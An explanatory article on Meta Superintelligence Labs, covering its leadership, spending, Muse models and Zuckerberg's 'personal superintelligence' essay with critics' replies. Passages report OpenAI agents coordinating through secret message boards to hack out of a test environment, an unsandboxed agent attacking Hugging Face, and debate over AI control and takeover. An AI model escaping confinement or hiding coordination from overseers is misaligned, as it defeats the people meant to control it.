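# Meta Superintelligence Labs and the pursuit of "personal superintelligence"

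## Why did Meta set up the lab, and who runs it?

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence division of Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025. He chose Alexandr Wang, who had run the data-labelling company Scale AI until that month, to lead it. MSL trains Meta's large AI models and builds consumer products that use them. It also includes FAIR, the fundamental research group Meta has had since 2013. Zuckerberg's stated aim for the division is "personal superintelligence" for everyone.

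Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all intellectual tasks, though the word has no agreed formal definition, as Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. People usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), an equally loose term for a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of work. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best capability of its time. When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but the company may keep the training data and code private. Meta's standing in AI before 2025 rested on releasing models with open weights.

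### Llama 4 and the call to Wang

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Zuckerberg spent billions of dollars trying to catch up. The open-weight Llama models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024 were a success, but Llama 4 flopped in April 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*, reports complaints that the release looked rushed, Meta disclosed too little, the performance figures seemed inflated, and open models from China's DeepSeek appeared to be ahead.

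Meta later confirmed the suspicion about the figures, admitting that it had used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores on particular tests, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026). The version that ordinary users received did worse. Meta was also developing Behemoth, a larger model in the same family, but its leaders doubted it was good enough and delayed its release.

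Meta was losing people too. Three of its leading researchers, Devi Parikh, Abhishek Das and Dhruv Batra, had left in 2024 to found a start-up. Joelle Pineau, who had led FAIR, also left. Boris Cherny, a software engineer, went to Meta's rival Anthropic and created its coding agent, Claude Code.

Zuckerberg began asking for advice shortly after Llama 4 came out. Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts what followed. The two men spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle was "talent density", the idea that a lab needs few people if they are very good. The second was a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg disliked the direction Llama 4 had taken and was ready to rebuild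 the team.

Wang and Zuckerberg told this story together on a podcast in October 2026, on the day they launched a new model, so it is the version that suits them. But the outline is probably right, because *Fortune* reported in June 2025 that the two began spending more time together that April, and Meta's next steps closely followed the memo.

Wang's background made him an odd choice. He had dropped out of MIT and was not a computer scientist, and Goldman thought Meta's many AI researchers might react badly to his appointment. But Zuckerberg wanted someone who could recruit the best people from other labs, and in his announcement he called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation".

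### The Scale AI deal

Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016. The company made its money by hiring contractors around the world to label the data that AI companies, including Meta and OpenAI, used to train their models. Meta already held shares in Scale when it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in June 2025, and Wang moved to Meta with some of his staff.

That price implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, which matches the figure in *Alexandr Wang*, Meta's official biography of him. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Zuckerberg had been willing to put in $5 billion and that Wang had countered with $20 billion.

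Meta had reasons not to buy Scale outright. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement to hire Mustafa Suleyman from the start-up Inflection, as had Amazon to take key staff from Adept and Google to bring back Noam Shazeer from Character.AI. Each buyer got the people and the technical knowledge without acquiring the company, and Goldman notes that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block. That mattered to Meta because the US Federal Trade Commission had taken it to court over its earlier acquisitions, and Judge James Boasberg had yet to rule. A non-voting minority stake gave Meta no formal control of Scale, but Meta didn't need control because it was mostly paying for Wang.

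The deal gave Scale's other customers reason to worry. A lab that sends out data for labelling gives its supplier a fair idea of what it is trying to teach its next model, and Meta, a competitor, now owned almost half of Scale. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and OpenAI also wound down its work with Scale. The deal therefore damaged the business in which Meta had just invested $14.3 billion, which further suggests that labelling was never the main attraction.

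### Recruits and pay

In his memo of 30 June, Zuckerberg brought all of Meta's AI work into MSL, including the teams that built its foundation models, the product teams, FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, an investor and the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, would lead MSL with him and run AI products and applied research. Daniel Gross, Friedman's partner in a venture capital firm, joined in July as Friedman's counterpart.

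AIwire (2025) described Wang and Friedman as co-leaders, but by August Friedman reported to Wang, according to TBPN Digest's *Meta restructures AI under Alex Wang* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show. The Verge had reported before the announcement that Friedman and Gross would both work under Wang, so describing Friedman as a co-leader may have been a courtesy. Shengjia Zhao, a researcher from OpenAI, became chief scientist on 25 July, according to TBPN Digest's *Nat Friedman officially joins Meta to build AI products* (2025). Zhao's team would train the models, and Friedman's would turn them into features for Meta's apps.

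The memo also named eleven researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Jack Rae and Huiwen Chang were among the scientists who joined that summer. Rae had worked on the early language models Gopher and Chinchilla at Google's DeepMind, and Chang had helped build image generators at Google, including one called Muse, which is also the name Meta later gave its own models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the departures to a burglary, and OpenAI began revising its pay to keep staff.

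Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe. One researcher thought his message was a hoax and didn't reply for days. He also tried to buy companies, but Ilya Sutskever turned down his offer for Safe Superintelligence, and talks with Thinking Machines Lab and the AI search company Perplexity broke down over price and strategy. Meta then hired Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and later Andrew Tulloch from Thinking Machines.

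Nearly all the pay figures in the press are reported offers. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg offered OpenAI and Google employees packages worth between $1 million and $100 million. The best-known case is Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme and co-founded the start-up Vercept. He reportedly declined $125 million, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted $250 million over four years. Meta has not published his contract. Such packages are largely shares, so their final value depends on the share price and how long the person stays.

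Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that Altman was being dishonest. He said that only a few people in senior posts could get that much, and that the money was a whole pay package rather than a signing bonus. He did not dispute the rough size of the largest offers.

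The confirmed pay figures are company-wide totals from Meta's accounts. Meta (2026) reported share-based pay of $20.4 billion for 2025, up 22% from $16.7 billion in 2024, while its number of employees grew by 6%. It also expected pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure, and attributed this to technical hires, "particularly AI". These totals cover some 79,000 people and do not show what any one person was paid, but they are consistent with a small group receiving very high pay.

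Money did not always attract or keep recruits. One venture capitalist knew of three cases in which someone chose OpenAI or Anthropic over Meta's offer, and *Wired* reported in August 2025 that two recruits had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta.

### Four teams, 600 job cuts and LeCun's exit

In August 2025, seven weeks after MSL was founded, Wang split it into four teams. Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence* summarises his internal memo, which Bloomberg had obtained.

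| Team | Leader in August 2025 | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Alexandr Wang | Trains the large language models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus | Long-term research |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Puts models and research into consumer products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Builds and runs the computing infrastructure |

Wang dissolved a fifth group, AGI Foundations, and its leaders, Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, moved to other projects under him. Nobody lost their job at this point. The biggest change for longer-serving staff was at FAIR, which had always worked like an academic department and published its results. It was now expected to supply ideas for TBD Lab's training runs.

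In October, Meta cut about 600 of the roughly 3,000 jobs in MSL. The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, where most of the expensive new recruits worked, lost nobody and kept hiring. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. He was applying the argument from his memo to Zuckerberg to people who had joined before him.

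Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR and was still Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November after shaping the company's AI research for over a decade. He gave a scientific reason for leaving, arguing that Meta and its rivals would reach a dead end by concentrating on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text. He wanted to build "world models", systems that represent the physical world, remember, and plan. His new company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.

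There is little reason to doubt that explanation, since LeCun had been sceptical of language models well before Wang arrived. In April 2025 he was already describing FAIR's goal as "advanced machine intelligence", the phrase that became his company's name. But the reorganisation probably made staying harder, because it tied his old laboratory to the approach he thought would fail, under a chief who had committed the division to it.

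### Who runs it in late 2026

Meta reorganised again in 2026, this time mostly outside MSL. In March it created an applied AI engineering group under Maher Saba, a vice president from its virtual reality unit. Saba reports to Bosworth, the technology chief, so a large part of Meta's AI workforce now answers to someone other than Wang, the chief AI officer. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as a way for Zuckerberg to keep product work moving whatever became of Wang's research. An internal memo described the group more modestly as "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster", and both readings may be true.

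The group grew fast. Meta moved about 7,000 employees into what it now calls Applied AI, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). That is more than twice the size of MSL in 2025, which is in tension with the principle that a lab does not need many people. The principle seems to hold for TBD Lab, with a much larger workforce around it to supply data and put the models into products.

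In May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and dropped plans to fill 6,000 vacancies. It cut managers most heavily because Zuckerberg wanted fewer layers of management and more money for AI. Some employees Meta had moved into Applied AI complained, and Meta let some of them look for other work. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that Meta had used AI systems and activity-monitoring data in ways that singled out people on medical, parental or family leave. By September, Meta was asking some Applied AI engineers if they wanted to be managers again.

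Senior researchers kept joining and leaving MSL. Luke Metz joined in August 2026 and reports directly to Wang, according to a person familiar with the move cited in Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024 and returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026. Two weeks after Metz joined MSL, Tulloch, a member of TBD Lab and one of the best-paid people in the industry, was leaving. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed his departure until Meta launched its Muse agent, but could not establish why he left. Rohit Patel, a director at MSL, left after eight years at Meta to start a small AI company, according to Press.pl's *Rohit Patel przestał być dyrektorem Meta AI. Od Zuckerberga odchodzą kolejne osoby*.

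Computing also has its own leadership. In January 2026 Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute to plan and build data centres, led by Gross and Santosh Janardhan, the infrastructure chief. Janardhan is now handing over to David Brown and will help with the transition until the end of March 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026).

Wang still heads MSL in late 2026, and its four-team plan remains in effect. He decides how Meta trains its models and who trains them. Bosworth's side of the company supplies much of the data and engineering, and Meta Compute supplies the machines. Only Zuckerberg has authority over all three groups.

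### The cost

Meta's capital spending, mainly on data centres and their equipment, was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year and listed MSL first and its core business second among the reasons for the increase. By July it had raised the range to between $130 billion and $145 billion, and in October it raised the lower end to $135 billion, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges to $64.6 billion*. The midpoint of that final range is almost double the 2025 figure. Meta does not publish MSL's share of the spending, some of which pays for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

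Meta's accounts show the strain. Capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, more than half of the quarter's revenue. Free cash flow, the cash left over after such investment, was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier. Operating profit also fell, but Gerut traces that to a $10 billion legal settlement over the safety of young users, so the fall has little to do with AI. Revenue grew by 26%, and Meta can sustain this level of spending for some time. To help pay for it, the company plans to move money out of virtual reality and create a new class of shares.

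Zuckerberg committed to most of this before he had a model to judge. "We haven't seen the models yet," he said of late 2025 in *Muse Wonder*, an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026). He described a cheque for "$100 billion, $200 billion" and recalled asking Wang whether he was sure it would work. He was speaking loosely, but the order of events is right, since MSL released its first model only in April 2026. At a gathering of executives in Hawaii at the end of 2025, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, took Wang aside several times to warn him that failure would be very bad for the company's finances. Wang remembers her saying, "I really need to impress on you that this model has to work."

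## What does Zuckerberg mean by "personal superintelligence", and does his argument hold?

Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human ability that every person has and directs towards their own goals. He set out the idea in a short Meta memo, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July 2025, a month after he announced MSL. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight", but that it was still an open question what people would use it for.

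Zuckerberg said that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work, leaving humanity to live "on a dole of its output". Meta would give it to individuals instead, because he thought progress had always come from people pursuing their own aspirations. The AI would know its user well and help them create things, have adventures and be a better friend. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software, and their main computing device to be a pair of glasses that could see and hear what the wearer could. He also promised that Meta would be careful about what it released as open source.

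Some readers doubted that Zuckerberg was describing superintelligence. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* pointed out that other AI executives talk of curing cancer or colonising Mars, while Zuckerberg offered smart glasses. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, took the word to mean "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs and algorithmic feeds", and AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* quoted him with approval. They had a point, since an assistant of ordinary human intelligence could do nearly everything the memo describes.

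Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized the contrast between empowering people and automating their work. In a reply that Futurism quoted, he argued that business owners are people too, and that they will choose to automate other people's jobs if Meta gives them superintelligence. Zuckerberg addressed the problem in 2026, arguing that computing power will always be finite, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than to replace existing workers. His argument holds only if demand from inventors keeps the price of computing above the wages of the workers it could replace, and he gives no estimate of either.

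### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg published a much longer statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August 2026. He wanted people to understand his values first, he told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models". The memo had asserted that individuals should direct superintelligence. The essay adds an argument that this is also the safe course:

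1. People hold conflicting values. Any single superintelligence would have to favour some values over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
2. Safety therefore cannot come from perfecting one system. It has to come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy or a market.
3. If a few companies, governments or AI systems held superintelligence, they would upset that balance. So as many people as possible should have it.

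He supports the conclusion with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while being wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. One person with superhuman cybersecurity skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, and all systems would become more secure.

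The premise about values is sound, but it is an objection only to a system that decides what is good for everyone. Safety researchers can pursue the more modest goal of building an AI that does what its operators intend, accepts correction and doesn't seize power. People with very different values can all want these properties, and billions of personal agents would need them as much as one central system would.

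The lawyer example depends heavily on the court. A trial has two parties, fixed rules and a judge who can restrain either side, so equal strength tends to produce a fair result. Zuckerberg's plan would also make the lawyers unequal, which is the imbalance he set out to remove. Meta would offer free versions of its AI to billions of people and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could buy far more superhuman legal work than a poor one.

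### Would mass adoption show that alignment is solved?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue its intended goals, though people disagree about whose intentions should count. Zuckerberg accuses most labs of using alignment to enforce a central set of values. He gives the example of a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Meta defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals and values rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits.

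Those limits matter more than Zuckerberg acknowledges. A perfectly loyal agent would help a swindler as diligently as anyone else, so somebody has to decide what agents will refuse. Meta decides this for its own agents, and its board now approves the safety criteria for releases. Like other labs, Meta therefore has to impose some values centrally, though it would refuse less than they do. Refusing less is a reasonable preference, and the school letter is a good example of a refusal that protects nobody.

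Zuckerberg then makes the much stronger claim that once billions of people are using and scrutinising superintelligent agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He reasons that mass adoption requires alignment, because people won't trust agents with sensitive tasks if the agents work against them.

But people use many things that do not serve their interests well. Billions use Meta's existing apps, which *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a reply in the technology newsletter Platformer, called "more tolerated than they are admired". (The reply's writer disclosed having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.) People stay with a service because it is free, because their friends use it, or because leaving is a nuisance. An agent that managed someone's money, messages and health would be harder to leave than a social network.

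Scrutiny by users has limits too. Zuckerberg's agent plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake, and they can easily tell whether a cake has worked, but they would find it harder to tell whether a superhuman financial adviser had steered them towards the second-best pension. Widespread use would expose many ordinary faults and provide fair evidence that agents handle everyday tasks reliably, but it would be poor evidence about errors or deceptions that users lack the knowledge to notice.

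Trust also builds up over time, so people's trust will mostly come from experience with weaker systems than the ones they end up relying on. A stronger successor may behave differently, particularly if it is better at evading supervision. In 2026, according to Platformer, OpenAI's agents used secret message boards to coordinate hacking out of a test environment, and recreated the boards after the company deleted them. Asking users whether they trusted ChatGPT would not have led anyone to expect this.

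### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg's general answer to misuse is that society must keep defenders stronger than attackers. He argues that defenders will run the same AI models as criminals with more computing power, and will sometimes have better models. This argument is more convincing for computer security than for biology.

In cybersecurity, the long-run case is good. Defenders can search their own code before attackers see it, and a single repair can protect every copy of a program. Zuckerberg notes that widely used open-source systems have become more secure because many people inspect them, and he expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He also cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. But the attacker in that incident was an OpenAI agent that should have been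 in an isolated test environment, so the incident also shows what a capable model can do before vulnerabilities are patched.

Most of the danger lies in that interval, because attackers can use a new model on the day they get it, while a hospital or a water company may need months to update its systems. Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the government copies of their models partway through training, along with technical staff, so that it can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public release. This is sensible, but it changes the theory, because defenders would now get their advantage from a period of deliberately unequal access. The length of that period therefore matters a great deal, and Zuckerberg wants to keep it short. He warns that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead, although he accepts longer delays when that lead is comfortable.

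Biology gives defenders fewer advantages. An attacker needs only one dangerous pathogen or toxin, while defenders have to detect it and then develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment or vaccine. More computing power mainly speeds up the development. Zuckerberg asks for humility here because there are few precedents. He writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to restrict the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than restricting knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. He would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

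Control of materials is Zuckerberg's best answer, because an attacker with excellent advice must still make the weapon. But those controls need to be in place before the models are released, and he doesn't make release conditional on them. The rarity of such attacks in past decades is weaker evidence than it looks, because few people who wanted to cause mass harm had the skill to do it, and AI would supply that skill. Waiting for harmful examples works only if the first ones are small. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that nobody can correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic.

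### Access and power

Some of the most useful criticism came from people who also want AI to be widely distributed. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, replied on the day the essay appeared. According to Shimabukuro's (2026) AI-assisted survey of the reactions, he objected that power can be balanced among a system's users without those users sharing control of the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta distributes access but keeps the power. Goertzel compared this to "home ownership in a company town".

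Goertzel's point has a technical side, since copies of one model are likely to share its faults. A billion agents from one company could fail in the same way at the same time, so they would be poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this, since he would like several frontier labs to build models with different values.

Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg about open-source AI in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Lane says people need shared access to it for protection because attackers can use AI against voting systems and the computers that run public benefits. But he says only Meta would gain if everyone used systems it designed, even fully open ones, and he wants as much competition as possible. Lane's version of the balance-of-power argument is better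 than Zuckerberg's because it relies on many independent developers and doesn't assume that one company's customers can check its power.

Critics repeatedly pointed to Zuckerberg's self-interest. Platformer noted that the essay's policy proposals closely fit Meta's business: faster construction of data centres, export controls that hold back Chinese rivals, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Self-interest doesn't make Zuckerberg wrong, and many of his critics share his worry about concentrated power. But where his evidence is thin, as it is on biology, the fact that he stands to gain from fast releases is a reason for more caution.

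Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, rejects the whole approach. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something exponentially more capable than people, when AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies. He wants governments to pause advanced AI development and favour controllable tools. Control is the main gap in Zuckerberg's theory, because a balance of power between the owners of AI systems protects people only if the owners can control those systems. Meta's own vice president of AI research, Dawn Song, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government for a framework to slow the pace of development.

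### Recursive self-improvement

The hardest problem for Zuckerberg's theory is one he raises himself, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain speeds up the next. He argues that any lab that refuses to devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. But a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear".

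Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, with 10 going to a self-improving system and 90 to people's own goals. The table shows effective units, which are computing power multiplied by efficiency.

| Situation | Self-improving system | People | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any improvement | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| The system becomes 100 times as efficient and keeps the gain | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
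| Everyone receives the gain | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

A majority of the computing power therefore gives people a majority of the intelligence only if the efficiency gains spread. They would not need all of the gain, since in this example they would keep their majority if their own computing became a little over 11 times as efficient. Without any sharing, they would keep it only if the self-improving system had less than one of the 100 units.

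It also matters how quickly improvements reach people. If the system doubles its efficiency every month, people starting from the same 90 to 10 split lose their majority of effective computing power once each improvement takes more than about three months to reach them. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations "within months", which may or may not be fast enough under these assumptions. Real gains could be slower or level off, and effective computing power is only a rough measure of power in the world.

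Meta's essay gives two answers. The first is that several labs might achieve recursive self-improvement at around the same time, so that their systems could check each other. Zuckerberg admits that this relies on at least some of the systems being benevolent, and that he sees no clear basis for expecting that. The second is that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence". Meta, other labs and cloud companies would together build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to people's goals. This treats a majority of computing power as though it were a majority of intelligence. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario would be labs keeping powerful models for themselves, so he presumably wants the gains to spread. But he doesn't say how quickly labs should pass them on, who would check how labs divide their computing power,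 or what would happen to a lab that cheated.

Zuckerberg also writes that a self-improving AI is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals". If its gains were shared by building them into everyone's personal agents, a system with its own goals would have helped design the agents that should keep it in check. He wants labs to watch its objectives carefully, and to coordinate and adjust if they see harmful behaviour. Labs would have to be able to detect that behaviour and still stop it, so his theory relies on the kind of technical control that the balance of power was meant to make less important.

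### Wang's warning

Wang discussed the same problem in much darker terms on 22 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, produced with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. "Superintelligence is arriving," Wang wrote on X. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expected models to be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and thought the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

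He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or over a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as humans in every field. He also criticised the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

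The post had more than eight million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness and said elected officials should be stopping the labs. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more such warnings people needed. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang answered that he had meant "this path is not inevitable". As evidence of Meta's caution, he cited its months-long delay of a Muse launch and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to devote the vast majority of their computing power to people rather than to AI self-improvement.

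Wang's remark about self-improvement is compatible with the August essay, because he was describing a process with no constraints and Zuckerberg proposes to limit the share of computing power that self-improvement gets. Wang's remark about a vastly more capable superintelligence is harder to reconcile with the essay, because if humanity could not control one such system, giving everyone their own would not obviously help. The two men also differ on inevitability. Zuckerberg justifies pursuing self-improvement by saying that any lab that abstains will fall behind, which is close to the fatalism that Wang called lazy. Wang also presented a delay of months as a mark of responsibility, three months after Zuckerberg had warned against policies that would delay American models by even one month.

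Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but he doubts that opposing it is enough. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He argued that once superintelligence exists, there will be strong pressure to let it take over, and every known alternative looks worse in some way. He thinks it would be reckless to keep building it without a good plan for what happens even if it is aligned. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had called that month for a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state, and that Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Wang also thought the next year would be decisive, but in Meta's defence he cited only measures it had already taken or proposed.

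## What has the lab released, and how open is it?

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, and at least one more each month from July to November. Meta has published the weights of only two, Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open. The rest are closed, so people can use them only in Meta's products or through its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model running on Meta's computers.

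| Date in 2026 | Release | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed: Meta AI app and website, API for selected partners |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed: Meta AI, first public API |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2, with the coding agent Muse Code | Closed at launch |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 8 September | The Muse agent | Consumer app, free with paid plans |
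| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Closed: API and Muse Code |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Closed: Muse Code subscribers only |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Meta's own licence |
| 9 November | Muse Ember | Closed: API |

### Muse Spark and the "scaling ladder"

Muse Spark accepts text and images, uses software tools, and reasons through a problem before answering. Meta described it as "small and fast by design" in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). In May, Meta began adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger, Threads and its smart glasses.

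The model was respectable but not leading. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, gave it 52 points and fourth place on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* reports that it beat its rivals on some health and image tests but trailed them in coding and agentic work, which involves carrying out a task in many steps. Meta admitted that the model was weaker in those two areas. The outside ranking mattered more than usual because Meta had inflated Llama 4's scores a year earlier.

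Meta presented the model mainly as proof that its new methods worked. Over nine months, it had rebuilt its system for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, changing the model's design, the optimisation and the choice of data. To measure the effect, it trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to the amount of computation used in training. Meta concluded in a technical post that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

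That figure describes the training method, not the total cost of training Muse Spark, which Meta did not disclose. Maverick was a weak, year-old baseline, so some of the gain was probably Meta catching up with techniques that other labs already had. Still, fourth place for a deliberately small model suggests that much of the improvement was real.

Meta calls its plan a "scaling ladder." It trains a modest-sized model, checks that performance rises with computation as predicted, and only then builds a bigger one. This approach is understandably appealing after the trouble with Behemoth.

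After pretraining, Meta trained Muse Spark with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Meta tracked how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16. Both rates rose steadily, which suggests that the model became more reliable without settling on a single approach. Accuracy also improved on tasks excluded from training.

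MSL penalised the model for thinking too long, since Meta pays for every step of reasoning across billions of users. Under this penalty, the model at first improved on some mathematics problems by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems with much shorter reasoning, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

Meta added Contemplating mode for the hardest questions. In this mode, several copies of the model reason in parallel and work together on an answer. This uses more computing power than a single copy, but the user waits about as long. Meta reported that the mode scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research. Meta compared it with Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT Pro.

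### From Spark 1.1 to Wonder

Muse Spark 1.1, released in July, upgraded the April model and was the first version that developers in general could build on. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) describes a model that can divide a project among several agents and operate a computer by clicking or by writing a script where that is faster. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But on its own main coding test, Meta called the model only "competitive with leading alternatives".

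The next version, Muse Spark 1.2, also focused on coding. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) notes that Meta trained the model together with Muse Code, so that its training took place in the software customers would use. Muse Spark 1.3 followed four weeks later at the same price, according to *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (Axios, 2026).

Muse Wonder came next, with a larger base model that Meta trained at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index at its October launch, level with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (53) and below Claude Opus 5.5 (58). Meta had nearly caught up, at least at launch. But only Muse Code subscribers can use Wonder Full. The score doesn't apply to the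 version that Meta sells through its API for $4 per million input tokens (words or parts of words).

The rise from 52 to 56 greatly understates the progress. If the two scores were on the same scale, April's small Muse Spark would have been one point behind GPT-6 Astra, so Artificial Analysis must have made its index harder in between. Zuckerberg called Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), which suggests that the claims for Muse Spark 1.1 were overstated.

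Meta also tried to address the suspicion, familiar since Llama 4, that labs train their models to do well on popular tests. It compared scores on the kinds of tasks it had trained for with scores on other kinds. Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than would be expected from Muse Spark 1.3's results, and Meta credits the larger base model. The result is plausible, but Meta chose both sets of tasks.

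Muse Ember, the newest model, is a cheap model for routine work such as extracting data from documents. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Ember scores 36 on the index, level with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, and costs about a third as much per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28. Haiku beats Ember by 34.9 to 27.2 on a test of whether code is good enough to merge into a real project.

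### The Muse agent

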